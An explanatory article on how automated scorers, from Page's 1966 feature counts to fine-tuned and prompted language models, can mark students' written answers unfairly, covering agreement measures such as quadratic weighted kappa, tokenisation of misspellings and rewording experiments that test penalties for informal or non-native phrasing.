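# Bias and subjectivity when language models or sentiment tools score students' written answers

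## How does software score a written answer, and what counts as bias?

An automated scorer is any software that gives a mark to a written answer. Schools, universities and testing bodies use them mainly to save labour. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) report in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* that marking one long exam in a large course takes hundreds of hours. The field has two branches: automated essay scoring, which judges the writing, the argument or both in long answers, and short-answer grading, which judges whether the content is right in answers of a phrase to a few sentences. Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) point out in *S-GRADES* that the branches developed with separate datasets and research communities.

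An invented example helps show how the different scorers work. A science test has the question "Why does a puddle disappear on a sunny day?" The rubric, the written rules for awarding marks, gives one mark for stating that the water takes in heat and one for stating that it turns into gas. The teacher's reference answer is "Heat from the sun gives water molecules enough energy to escape into the air as vapour." A student writes: "The sun heets it up so the tiny bits of water get zippy and fly off as gas." The answer has a misspelling and odd vocabulary, but it makes both points and deserves two marks.

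### Four kinds of automated scorer

The oldest scorers count features of the text. Project Essay Grade, which dates from 1966, set the pattern, and its founder, Ellis Page, described the method in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. Page separated the qualities that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, from the things a computer could count that tend to go with them, such as the share of uncommon words. Page called the former "trins" and the latter "proxes". At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, the program counted 30 proxes in each essay, and a standard regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' marks:

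$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

Each *x* is a count or an average, and each *b* is its weight. Longer words went with higher marks (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match), while common words (−0.48) and spelling errors (−0.21) went with lower ones. Together, the 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' marks. When Page compared the computer with four human judges on 138 new essays, no one could have identified the computer from the table of correlations.

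Page built the system for essays, and the puddle answer shows why it would be a poor fit for science. The student's words average 3.2 letters, compared with 4.4 in the reference answer. Most are common, and one is misspelled. All of this would lower the score, yet none of the features in the sum relates to evaporation. Page conceded that the programs largely ignored word order, so a scrambled version of the answer would score about the same.

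Page already had in mind a routine to compare a student's essay with a master essay. Reference-based scorers do this, in the simplest case by counting shared words. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two together. The puddle answer and the reference answer share only "the", "sun", "water" and "as", which is 4 words out of 28, or 0.14. The nonsensical answer "Water molecules in the air give the sun enough energy to escape as heat" shares 11 words out of 17, or 0.65. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, describe both failures. An answer can share the reference's words but reverse its meaning, or keep the meaning but share hardly any words. Refinements give rare words more weight, or compare numerical representations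 of meaning instead of words.

*Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) describes a stricter, related method used for international tests. This exact-matching system copies a verified mark to any new answer identical to one that people have already marked. The paper also cites a study in which automatically cleaning the text before matching let the software score 5.1% more answers but reduced accuracy by 0.5%. An exact-matching system could not match "get zippy" unless an earlier student had written the same sentence.

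Fine-tuned models replaced hand-picked features with learning from examples. Developers start with a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. As Todorov, Klunder and Belloni explain in *Evaluating the Potential of LLMs for Better Short Answer Scoring*, developers then replace the model's output layer with one that produces marks and train the whole model on answers that people have scored, adjusting its internal weights until its marks come close to the human marks. Whether the puddle answer gets its two marks now depends a good deal on the training set. The model is more likely to award them if human markers gave credit to earlier students who wrote about "little bits" that "fly away" than if every good answer in the set contained "molecules" and "evaporate".

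A teacher can prompt a general language model to score answers by describing the task in words, with few or no scored examples. In the exams that Habibullah and colleagues studied, the prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's work, and the model returned a score with a written reason. Such a model can usually connect "tiny bits of water get zippy" with molecules gaining energy, because its training covered many ways of phrasing the same idea. It is weaker at applying the marking standard, which it has to learn from a short description rather than from hundreds of marked scripts.

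Newer models do not always score answers more accurately than older ones. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on two biology questions about why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. The rubric had ten yes-or-no points, and each scorer was compared with one human expert. A second expert differed from the first on an average of 0.20 points per answer for one question and 0.29 for the other. A BERT-type model fine-tuned on answers from 669 students differed on 0.79 and 0.88. GPT-5.2, prompted with ten examples per point, differed on 1.66 and 1.42, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 0.91 and 3.86. Newer models have since replaced both, and the prompts had been written for the older GPT-4o, which may have made their scoring less accurate.

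Results from later in the year look better for prompting. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tried 523 combinations of prompt settings and 15 openly available models on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human marker with the best-performing combination kept or improved the markers' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. A school that picks one model and one prompt without testing them cannot count on this result, because it comes from the best of the 523 combinations.

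### Scoring content and scoring writing

Whether "heets" and "zippy" should lower the student's score depends on the test's construct, which the *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure." A construct-irrelevant difference is a difference in scores that comes from anything else. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the example of a maths test so heavy in language that it ends up testing reading.

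The construct in the puddle question is knowledge of evaporation, so a mark lost for spelling is a construct-irrelevant difference. Content scoring usually ignores mistakes in spelling and grammar, according to *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*. In a writing test, the same mistakes may be part of the construct. A 20-point essay rubric in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) gives 8 points for content, 8 for language and 4 for structure. The language score is based on the number of errors. Up to two errors earn 8 points, three or four earn 7, and more than twelve put the essay in the lowest band. "Zippy" could also lose credit in a writing test if the task called for formal English, though it might earn some in a short story.

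The length of an answer does not determine whether writing quality should count towards its score. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) built a scorer for short essay-like answers about handling problems at work and in teams. They treated spelling, grammar and organisation as irrelevant because the test was about personal and professional skills. Developers can also misjudge what a question is meant to measure. One sample prompt from Todorov and colleagues told the model to focus on grammar, variety of vocabulary and relevance, yet their dataset included a biology question on how substances cross a cell membrane. Under that prompt, a student who explained the biology correctly could lose marks for using plain English.

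### Bias and subjectivity

Suppose a scorer gives the puddle answer one mark instead of two. People might call the result biased for three quite different reasons.

A scorer may be harsh and take a mark from everyone. NCME lists systematic error in a test score as one meaning of bias, and that error can make scores too low or too high. In *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT* (Chang and Ginter, 2024), teachers had failed 59 of 200 pass-or-fail answers, while GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, failed only 18. Models also differ in severity, the steady tendency to score lower than others do. Zhao and Li had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score the same 996 science answers from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.16, 2.08 and 1.99. GPT and Qianwen ranked the answers in much the same order (a correlation of 0.90), so the gap hardly matters for ranking students, but it matters a lot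 when there is a pass mark. At a cut-off of 3, GPT accepted 69% of the answers officially labelled correct and Qianwen accepted 50%. The prompt also affects severity. When Habibullah and colleagues added a "harsh" instruction that withheld partial credit, GPT-5.5's average error on a programming exam rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks out of 35.

A scorer can also be about right on average and still treat groups differently, for instance by under-scoring English learners (students a school system classes as still learning English). In discussions of fairness, bias usually means this kind of difference in treatment. Baumartz and colleagues mention a system for scoring scientific argument, built without large language models, that gave English learners lower ratings. A lower average does not prove unfairness, since groups may differ in what they know. Measures of group fairness are meant to separate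 unfair scoring from differences in knowledge.

A scorer may also be biased by an answer's wording. If "get zippy" earns one mark and "gain energy" earns two, with everything else the same, the scorer is responding to a difference in wording that should not affect the mark. Researchers test for this by rewording an answer without changing its content and comparing the scores. When Walsh and Ivan put random typing errors into 545 answers, the marks from their scorer, which used GPT-5-series models, hardly changed until about a third of the characters were wrong.

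A scorer can have any of these faults without the others, but sensitivity to wording easily leads to unequal treatment of groups. If students from one region use "zippy" more often than others, they lose more marks, even though the software has no information about where they live. Sensitivity to wording can also affect individual students. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues give the example of students who write concisely and get different scores from equally skilled classmates.

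Random variation is different from steady error. In Zhao and Li's study, GPT's scores matched exactly from one run to the next only 36% of the time, but the average gap was 0.24 points on the four-point scale. This variation can affect the result of a student on a borderline. Averaging the scores from repeated runs reduces it, but doesn't reduce steady error.

Subjectivity is something else, the part of a mark that the rubric leaves to judgement. In the essay rubric in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, one line is based on a count of errors and the next on whether the expression is "mostly appropriate", which two careful markers could read differently. Page saw the same contrast in 1966, when groups of eight English teachers rated 256 essays and their pooled ratings were more reliable for mechanics (0.85) than for creativity (0.72). Narrow rules leave less to judgement. On their ten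 yes-or-no biology points, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues report agreement between two human experts of 0.89 to 0.98 on kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

Two markers can disagree about a subjective point without either being biased. Scoring the point with software still involves judgement. A fine-tuned model learns from its human markers' decisions, and a prompted model's score depends on how it interprets what the rubric leaves open.

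### Measuring agreement: quadratic weighted kappa

Most studies check an automated scorer against human marks, and the usual yardstick is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce if each kept the same overall spread of marks but handed them out at random. Large disagreements count for more, because the measure squares the gap. The formula, which Seuti and Ray Choudhury give in an equivalent form, is:

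$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\left(\frac{a-b}{k-1}\right)^2$$

*D* is the total weighted disagreement, *n* is the number of answers that got mark *a* from one marker and *b* from the other, and *k* is the number of possible marks. The top of the fraction uses the actual counts and the bottom uses the counts expected by chance. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

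Take ten answers to the puddle question, each marked 0, 1 or 2 by a teacher and by a machine:

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher: 0** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Teacher: 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Teacher: 2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

With three possible marks, a gap of one mark has a weight of ¼ and a gap of two marks has a weight of 1. The four one-mark gaps have a weighted sum of 4 × ¼ = 1. Multiplying each row total by each column total and dividing by ten gives the gaps expected by chance, which are 4.8 one-mark gaps and 1.8 two-mark gaps. Their weighted sum is 4.8 × ¼ + 1.8 = 3, so QWK is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

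Suppose instead that the machine matched the teacher on eight answers rather than six, but gave one 0-mark answer full marks and one full-mark answer nothing. The totals stay the same and the observed sum rises to 2, so QWK drops to 0.33 even though more of the marks match the teacher's.

Published QWK values are hard to compare across tests, partly because QWK tends to rise with the number of possible marks, as Chang and Ginter note. They cite surveys in which most short-answer systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Small differences also need careful interpretation. In *Multi-task Learning for Automated Essay Scoring with Sentiment Analysis*, Muangkammuen and Fukumoto (2020) trained an essay scorer to predict both the essay's mark and whether words were positive or negative, and QWK went from 0.762 to 0.763.

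QWK's main limitation for studying bias is that it doesn't show whether the machine marks more harshly or more leniently than the teacher. Swapping the teacher's marks with the machine's gives the same result. QWK also doesn't show whose answers were marked wrongly. In the table above, the machine marked two answers too low and two too high. If English learners wrote the two that lost a mark and their classmates wrote the two that gained one, QWK would still be 0.67.

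## How can a correct answer in unusual words lose marks?

A feature-counting scorer like Page's directly lowers the mark for short, common or misspelt words, because its only inputs are counts of such features. Scorers meant to respond to content can also miss a correct answer if its words are unfamiliar, for reasons that depend on how the scorer works.

### Similarity to a reference answer

The reference answer to the puddle question was "Heat from the sun gives water molecules enough energy to escape into the air as vapour." Suppose one student writes, with perfect spelling, "Sunshine warms the puddle until its tiniest bits fly off as gas." Another writes, "Heat from the sun never gives water molecules enough energy to escape into the air as vapour." The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but Jaccard similarity ranks them the other way round:

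$$J_{\text{correct paraphrase}} = \frac{2}{25} = 0.08 \qquad J_{\text{wrong answer}} = \frac{15}{16} = 0.94$$

The paraphrase shares only "the" and "as" with the reference answer, while the wrong answer contains every word of it and adds one. Changing the pass mark doesn't help, because any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the wrong answer.

This case isn't unusual, because people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports that, among sentences written to test AI software, reversed sentences had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites had about 0.06.

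Sentence embeddings are the usual attempt at a cure. An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The scorer compares the student's list **a** with the reference answer's list **r** by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

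A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Embeddings handle synonyms fairly well, so "sunshine" can count as close to "heat from the sun". They handle negation less well, which reverses a sentence's meaning but keeps its topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human judges rated as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

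Cao then ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase's embedding was closer than the negation's in 77% of cases. When people had rated them as only roughly equivalent, the negation's was closer in 52%. Many correct student answers are probably only roughly equivalent to the reference answer, because students leave out details that it includes.

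When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two embedding models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But deciding whether to accept an answer requires a similarity cut-off, and the best cut-off typically moved by about 0.26 on the cosine scale between texts that shared many words with the original and texts that shared few, so no single cut-off suited both. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes an answer checker with a default cut-off of 0.8. On Frias's sentences, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. The test sets had only ten pairs per condition and contained no student answers.

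In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues used four embedding models to compare 2,273 real students' answers from a computer science course with reference answers. The correlation between an answer's similarity to the reference and its human grade was only 0.48 to 0.54. Similarity predicted the grade especially poorly when it was low, as it would be for a correct answer in unusual words. In their method, a teacher grades about 15 answers to each question, and the software uses them to fit a curve that converts similarity into a grade. The typical error was then about 0.7 points out of 5. The curve adapts to questions that have many good answers, but it still gives the same grade to any two answers with the same similarity, even if one is an original explanation and the other is muddled.

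### Rare phrasings in the training data

Fine-tuning reduces a model's total error over all the answers in its training set, so common phrasings have far more influence than rare ones. Suppose that 200 students answering the puddle question wrote "evaporates" and two wrote that the water "gets zippy". If the model scores only the two "zippy" answers wrongly, fixing them would barely change its total error. When another student writes "zippy", the model has to rely on what the rest of the answer has in common with earlier ones. If plain, everyday vocabulary usually went with low marks in the training set, the new answer is likely to get a low mark too.

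Trained scorers can mark answers fairly well from vocabulary alone. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (2014) tested this on ASAP-SAS, a public set of ten short-answer questions for school students. Adding sentence structure and other new features to a scorer based on word choice improved its weighted kappa by only about 0.009, although the rubrics required more than the right words. Modern language models represent sentence structure much better, but fine-tuning doesn't stop them from relying on vocabulary where it predicts the marks well.

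Wrong answers also vary more than right ones. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, the embeddings of students' answers became more scattered as the answers got worse. A correct answer in rare words may therefore be far from the other correct answers and close to mostly wrong ones.

In *Automatic Short Math Answer Grading via In-context Meta-learning* (2022), a trained scorer took marks off a student who misspelt "equals" on a question whose usual correct answer was 15/3 = 5, although the human marker had understood the answer. Harmless extra words such as "I think that it is" also caused scoring errors. These are selected mistakes on one difficult question, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

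### Polish and familiarity in prompted models

A prompted model relies mainly on its general training, where good explanations are mostly written in fluent, edited prose. It can therefore use polish as a clue to quality even when the rubric gives no credit for it. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, argues that learning to predict internet text favours fluency and surface patterns over the comprehension that marking requires.

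Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of language models judging text written by other language models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth model, GPT-4o, was closer to neutral.

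Familiar wording may also affect marks. Language models tend to prefer their own text, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that traces this partly to how familiar the text is to the model. The effect looks modest. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a model's preference and how unlikely the text was according to the model was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The model also tended to prefer English answers over Chinese ones that were equally predictable.

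Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from applying a rubric to one, and a clear rubric may weaken these preferences. Walsh and Ivan tested a scorer that was meant to ignore writing quality, and its marks generally held steady when they changed the sophistication of the writing. The scorer was their own company's, and it also used a formula fitted to thousands of human-marked answers.

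### How a tokeniser breaks up a child's spelling

Spelling causes a separate problem because a language model doesn't usually receive words letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model a number for each. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that builds the vocabulary by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring symbols that appear together most often in a sample of text. This turns frequent words into single tokens and leaves rarer words in pieces. A very common typing error such as "teh" can also get its own token.

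Children's phonetic spellings are rarely common enough for that. In a third-grade story that Hardy reprints, a child spells "exercise" as "exersiez". A tokeniser that stores "exercise" as one token might cut the child's version into "ex", "ers" and "iez". An adult can sound the word out, but the model has to infer it from the surrounding words and three fragments that have little to do with exercise. If it fails, the student loses credit for an idea that a teacher would have recognised.

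Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenisers. They gave the models easy questions, then the same questions with spelling mistakes and other realistic changes. Models with standard tokenisers, which split text into parts of words, handled the changes worse than two models with unconventional tokenisers. One of those two tokenisers works on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so a misspelling changes only a few units instead of replacing the whole word.

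Larger models often recover from an unusual split. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed Chinese text to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct one character at a time, and the model's performance on two tests fell by only about 3%. The text was spelt correctly, though, so the experiment didn't test misspelling. *Who's the Best Detective?* (2023) used children's writing and found that GPT-3 and an older type of model struggled with fourth-graders' spelling when picking out incoherent answers to maths questions. Walsh and Ivan's newer scorer withstood heavy typing errors, but those were random errors in university students' writing. Misspelling is probably less of a danger with newer models, though young children's spelling remains a harder test.

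### Hardy's meta-analysis

Hardy looked for broader patterns by pooling 890 results from eight studies published between 2019 and 2026. All eight used the ASAP-SAS questions, five of which are about science and five about reading passages. Each result is the QWK between human marks and one model's marks on one question. Hardy first converted every QWK, κ, to a scale better suited to statistical modelling:

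$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}\right)$$

A regression then estimated how *y* changed with the type of question, the type and size of the model, its tokeniser, and how well human markers agreed on the same question. It allowed for likely similarities between results from the same study, model, training method or question.

Agreement was lower on the reading questions, which Hardy treats as more dependent on meaning. A science answer often has to name specific things, but an answer about a character can be right in many different words. The lower agreement on reading questions is the firmest finding, because the estimate was negative in all seven versions of the main analysis and its margin of error excluded zero each time.

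GPT-style models also agreed with human markers less than encoder models such as BERT did. An encoder interprets each word using the words on both sides of it, while a GPT-style model works from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. Hardy puts the difference at 0.37, but warns readers to consider only the direction of the coefficients, not their size.

Even the direction is less certain here than for reading questions. The margin of error included zero in four of the seven main versions. One study supplied 360 of the 890 results, and its median QWK was 0.45, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 in the other seven. When Hardy left out that study and one other that had data problems, GPT-style models still did worse, but the margin of error included zero in eight of nine versions.

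The comparison also mixes the type of model with the way researchers used it. All the results from BERT and related encoders came from fine-tuning, whereas 490 of the 570 results from models such as GPT-4 and Llama came from prompting alone. Hardy's regression adjusts for training method, but the data include no prompted encoders to compare with the prompted GPT-style models. Part of the gap may come from the encoders' training on marked examples.

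Hardy found no link between the questions human markers disagreed on and the ones models scored badly. The clearest example is a question that asks students to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. The human markers agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.97, while the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. When Hardy tested models on the question, they often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, although the first is a passing emotion and the second an action. A school therefore can't assume that software will mark a question well just because teachers find it easy to mark.

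The data limit how far these findings apply. Hardy found 75 studies that had tested language models on ASAP-SAS, but excluded 65 because they didn't report QWK or didn't cover all ten questions, and suspects that many left out poor results. The models are also old, ranging from BERT through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 mini, with none from the GPT-5 generation. Apart from a small test in which the prompt gave the student's race, Hardy's evidence concerns agreement on whole sets of answers and doesn't separate the unusually worded ones.

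### Why partly correct answers fare worst

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues come closer to individual answers. For their two biology questions, they also grouped the answers of 152 students by how many of the ten points the first expert had awarded, and counted how often each scorer disagreed with that expert. These are the results for the question about smoking:

| Scorer | Average disagreements: no points correct | 4 to 7 points correct | All 10 points correct |
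|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 | 0.12–0.45 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.09 | 0.91–1.44 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.80 | 1.22–1.61 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.10 | 2.25–2.96 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.60 | 2.17–2.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.80 | 2.61–3.50 | 0.09 |

Each range covers the averages for answers with four, five, six and seven correct points. The software did worst on these partly correct answers, but the second expert did not. More marked examples helped, and the fine-tuned model did better on these answers than any of the GPT models. Results for the anaemia question were similar, except that Claude Opus 4.5 did badly at almost every level.

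The direction of the errors is also clear at the two ends of the scale. If all ten points are correct, any disagreement means the scorer withheld a point the student deserved. GPT-5.2 withheld an average of 0.09 points on the smoking question and none on the anaemia question, so the best students lost almost no marks with it, whatever wording they chose. The fine-tuned model withheld 0.27 and 1.18 points respectively. If no points are correct, any disagreement means the scorer awarded an undeserved point, and Claude Opus 4.5 awarded an average of 5.57 on the anaemia question.

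Older models graded correct answers more harshly in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education* (Grévisse, 2024). GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro graded 2,288 answers from medical courses, and both took points off many answers that the teacher had given full marks. They too agreed with the teacher less on partly correct answers. They were probably harsher partly because they chose a single overall grade, while Gurin Schleifer and colleagues asked for a separate yes or no on each point.

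Unusual answers often end up in the middle range for two reasons. First, some belong there, because a student who is still learning a topic may explain one step in textbook terms, describe another in everyday words and leave out a third. Second, partly correct answers vary more than fully correct ones. If an answer is marked on ten yes-or-no points, there is one way to get all ten right but 252 ways to get exactly five right, so any particular mixture is likely to be rare in the training data or the examples in a prompt.

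Other answers are fully correct, but the scorer puts them in the middle. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 small open models sort answers to science questions into five categories, including "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". They estimated how hard each answer was to grade with a model from test theory:

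$$P(\text{model } i \text{ grades answer } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)})$$

Here θ is the model's grading ability, *b* is the answer's difficulty, *u* adjusts for how well the model handles the particular question, and σ converts the total into a probability. As difficulty rose, the models increasingly labelled answers "partially correct", including answers that experts had marked fully correct. They tended to choose this middle category when they couldn't classify an answer.

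The harder answers shared fewer words with the reference answer and were less like other students' answers. This fits the idea that unusual wording causes errors, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2 in magnitude. The analysis also doesn't separate original, correct answers from vague or incomplete ones, which can be just as far from the reference. Some errors also favoured students, as the models often labelled difficult, partly correct answers as fully correct.

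The same uncertainty affects all the studies of agreement, because measures such as QWK don't show whether a scorer is too harsh or too lenient. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues didn't examine the direction of the errors, but they suggest doing so in future work and note earlier signs that language models over-score incorrect answers. In Hardy's character-trait example, low agreement came at least partly from too much credit. Lower agreement on unusual answers therefore doesn't prove that scorers mark them down. To show that, researchers have to reword answers and compare the scores.

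## Does the score change when only the wording changes?

Students who write differently may also differ in what they know, so comparing their marks can't isolate the effect of wording. A rewording experiment avoids this problem by giving an automated scorer two versions of the same answer, such as one with "get zippy" and one with "gain energy". If the two versions get different marks, the difference can't come from the student's knowledge.

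### What the comparison needs

For each answer, researchers subtract the reworded version's score from the standard version's score, so a positive difference is a penalty. They often report the average penalty along with Cohen's *d*, which in this design divides the average by the spread of the penalties:

$$\Delta_i = s(\text{standard version}_i) - s(\text{reworded version}_i) \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}$$

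A high *d* means the penalty was consistent, not necessarily large. If every answer lost between 0.1 and 0.2 points out of 10, *d* would be very high, though hardly any student would notice.

This reasoning is valid only if the rewording keeps the content the same. "Get zippy" is vaguer than "gain energy", and a strict teacher might not give it the mark. A scorer that did the same would be responding to content, but the experiment would count the lost mark as a penalty for wording. Researchers also need to know how much the marks vary between runs on identical input.

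*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how thoroughly researchers can check that rewording preserves meaning, although it tested research papers rather than student answers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers, once with the vocabulary and sentence patterns that linguists associate with native English writers and once with those of non-native writers. Both versions stayed grammatical, and their similarity to the originals was above 0.99 in both embeddings and vocabulary. Those scores alone are weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because a text that reversed the meaning of a few sentences could also reach them. A separate measure of factual consistency gave 0.96 out of 1 for the native version and 0.98 for the non-native one.

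The team had each model review ten papers ten times to measure random variation. To test whether their method could detect bias, they also told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, and it preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Without that instruction, it scored the native version higher for 17% of papers and the non-native version higher for 14%, a gap that chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also favoured the two versions about equally often. All three models favoured confident wording over hedged wording, although a hedge can also change what a sentence claims.

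### Essays

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) report the largest penalties in any of the student experiments, in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They set 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 argumentative essays on social topics. For each of these 60 questions, they wrote a correct answer in standard academic English and three reworded versions of it, which made 180 reworded answers. One version had grammar and spelling errors, one used slang and other informal language, and one had phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8".

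Two openly available models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The prompt included a rubric based on how correct and complete the answer was. It also told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. These are the average penalties for essays:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
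|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language had a *d* of 4.25, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points. Nearly every essay must have lost about two points, so a few outliers can't explain the average.

It is less certain that the two versions of each essay deserved the same mark. The team wrote both versions and set one human score per question, and nobody marked the reworded texts. Turning formal prose into slang can easily drop a qualification or blur the link between a claim and its support. The experiment also had no rewording in equally formal English, which would have let the team separate the marks lost to informality from those lost by departing from a carefully composed original.

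Each figure in the table is based on 20 essays. That is enough to detect penalties this consistent, but 20 essays by the same small team can't represent the range that students write.

The penalties broke the marking rules in the prompt. They might still be fair in a test of formal writing, where formality is part of what is being assessed.

Real essays lost marks too, though the changes to them were artificial. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, took 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 (roughly ages 12 to 16). They asked GPT-4o for a mark out of 100 "based on content, ignoring language errors". A program then altered the essays in one of four ways:

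- It misspelt words.
- It replaced English nouns with Spanish ones, such as "Tierra" for "Earth".
- It replaced words with Spanish look-alikes, such as "océano" for "ocean".
- It mixed the two languages within a phrase, as in "en la Earth".

Each change affected 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words or phrases eligible for it.

GPT-4o scored every original twice, which matters because the team sorted the essays into four groups by their first score. The lowest group contains some essays whose first mark was unluckily low, and these tend to rise on a second scoring even if nobody touches them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing the rewording with the repeat scoring removes it, because the original score cancels out of the averages:

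$$(\text{original} - \text{reworded}) - (\text{original} - \text{repeat}) = \text{repeat} - \text{reworded}$$

In that comparison, every kind of change lowered the average mark in every group, and marks generally fell further as the program altered more words. Before the correction, better essays lost more marks than weaker ones, but regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern anyway.

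Marks for the weakest essays also became erratic. When the program replaced 40% of eligible words with Spanish look-alikes, one essay rose from 15 to 60 and another fell from 45 to 0. These are extreme cases from a group of 1,767, but marks in that group generally varied more after the changes than when GPT-4o rescored the original essays. An individual student can therefore lose many marks even when the average penalty is small.

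The program chose words at random, and bilingual students are unlikely to mix languages that way. At the highest settings, a human marker might also struggle to follow the essay. Meng and colleagues consider that difficulty unfair in itself, because the test isn't meant to measure spelling or choice of language. A school would also want to know whether teachers mark the same texts down.

Newer models may still be sensitive to style. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 real psychology essays. All three gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, and were more sensitive to these features than human examiners. Nobody reworded the essays, so students who wrote elaborate sentences may also have had better ideas, but the comparison with human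 examiners makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Answers with a checkable solution

Jadhav and colleagues found almost no penalty in mathematics and programming. The penalty was statistically significant in only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and type of rewording, in which Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Llama's average penalty for informal mathematics answers was 0.35 points, but the effect size (*d*) was only 0.26, so the penalties must have varied a great deal. This suggests a few answers lost several points and most lost little or nothing.

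The team attributes the contrast with essays to how subjective the marking is. A model can recognise that *x* = 4 is right however the student introduces it, while judging an argument requires assessing its quality more broadly. That is plausible, but the materials may also have contributed. Rewording can leave an equation or a piece of code intact, so the part of the answer that decides the mark hardly changes, whereas in an essay it affects everything the model has to judge.

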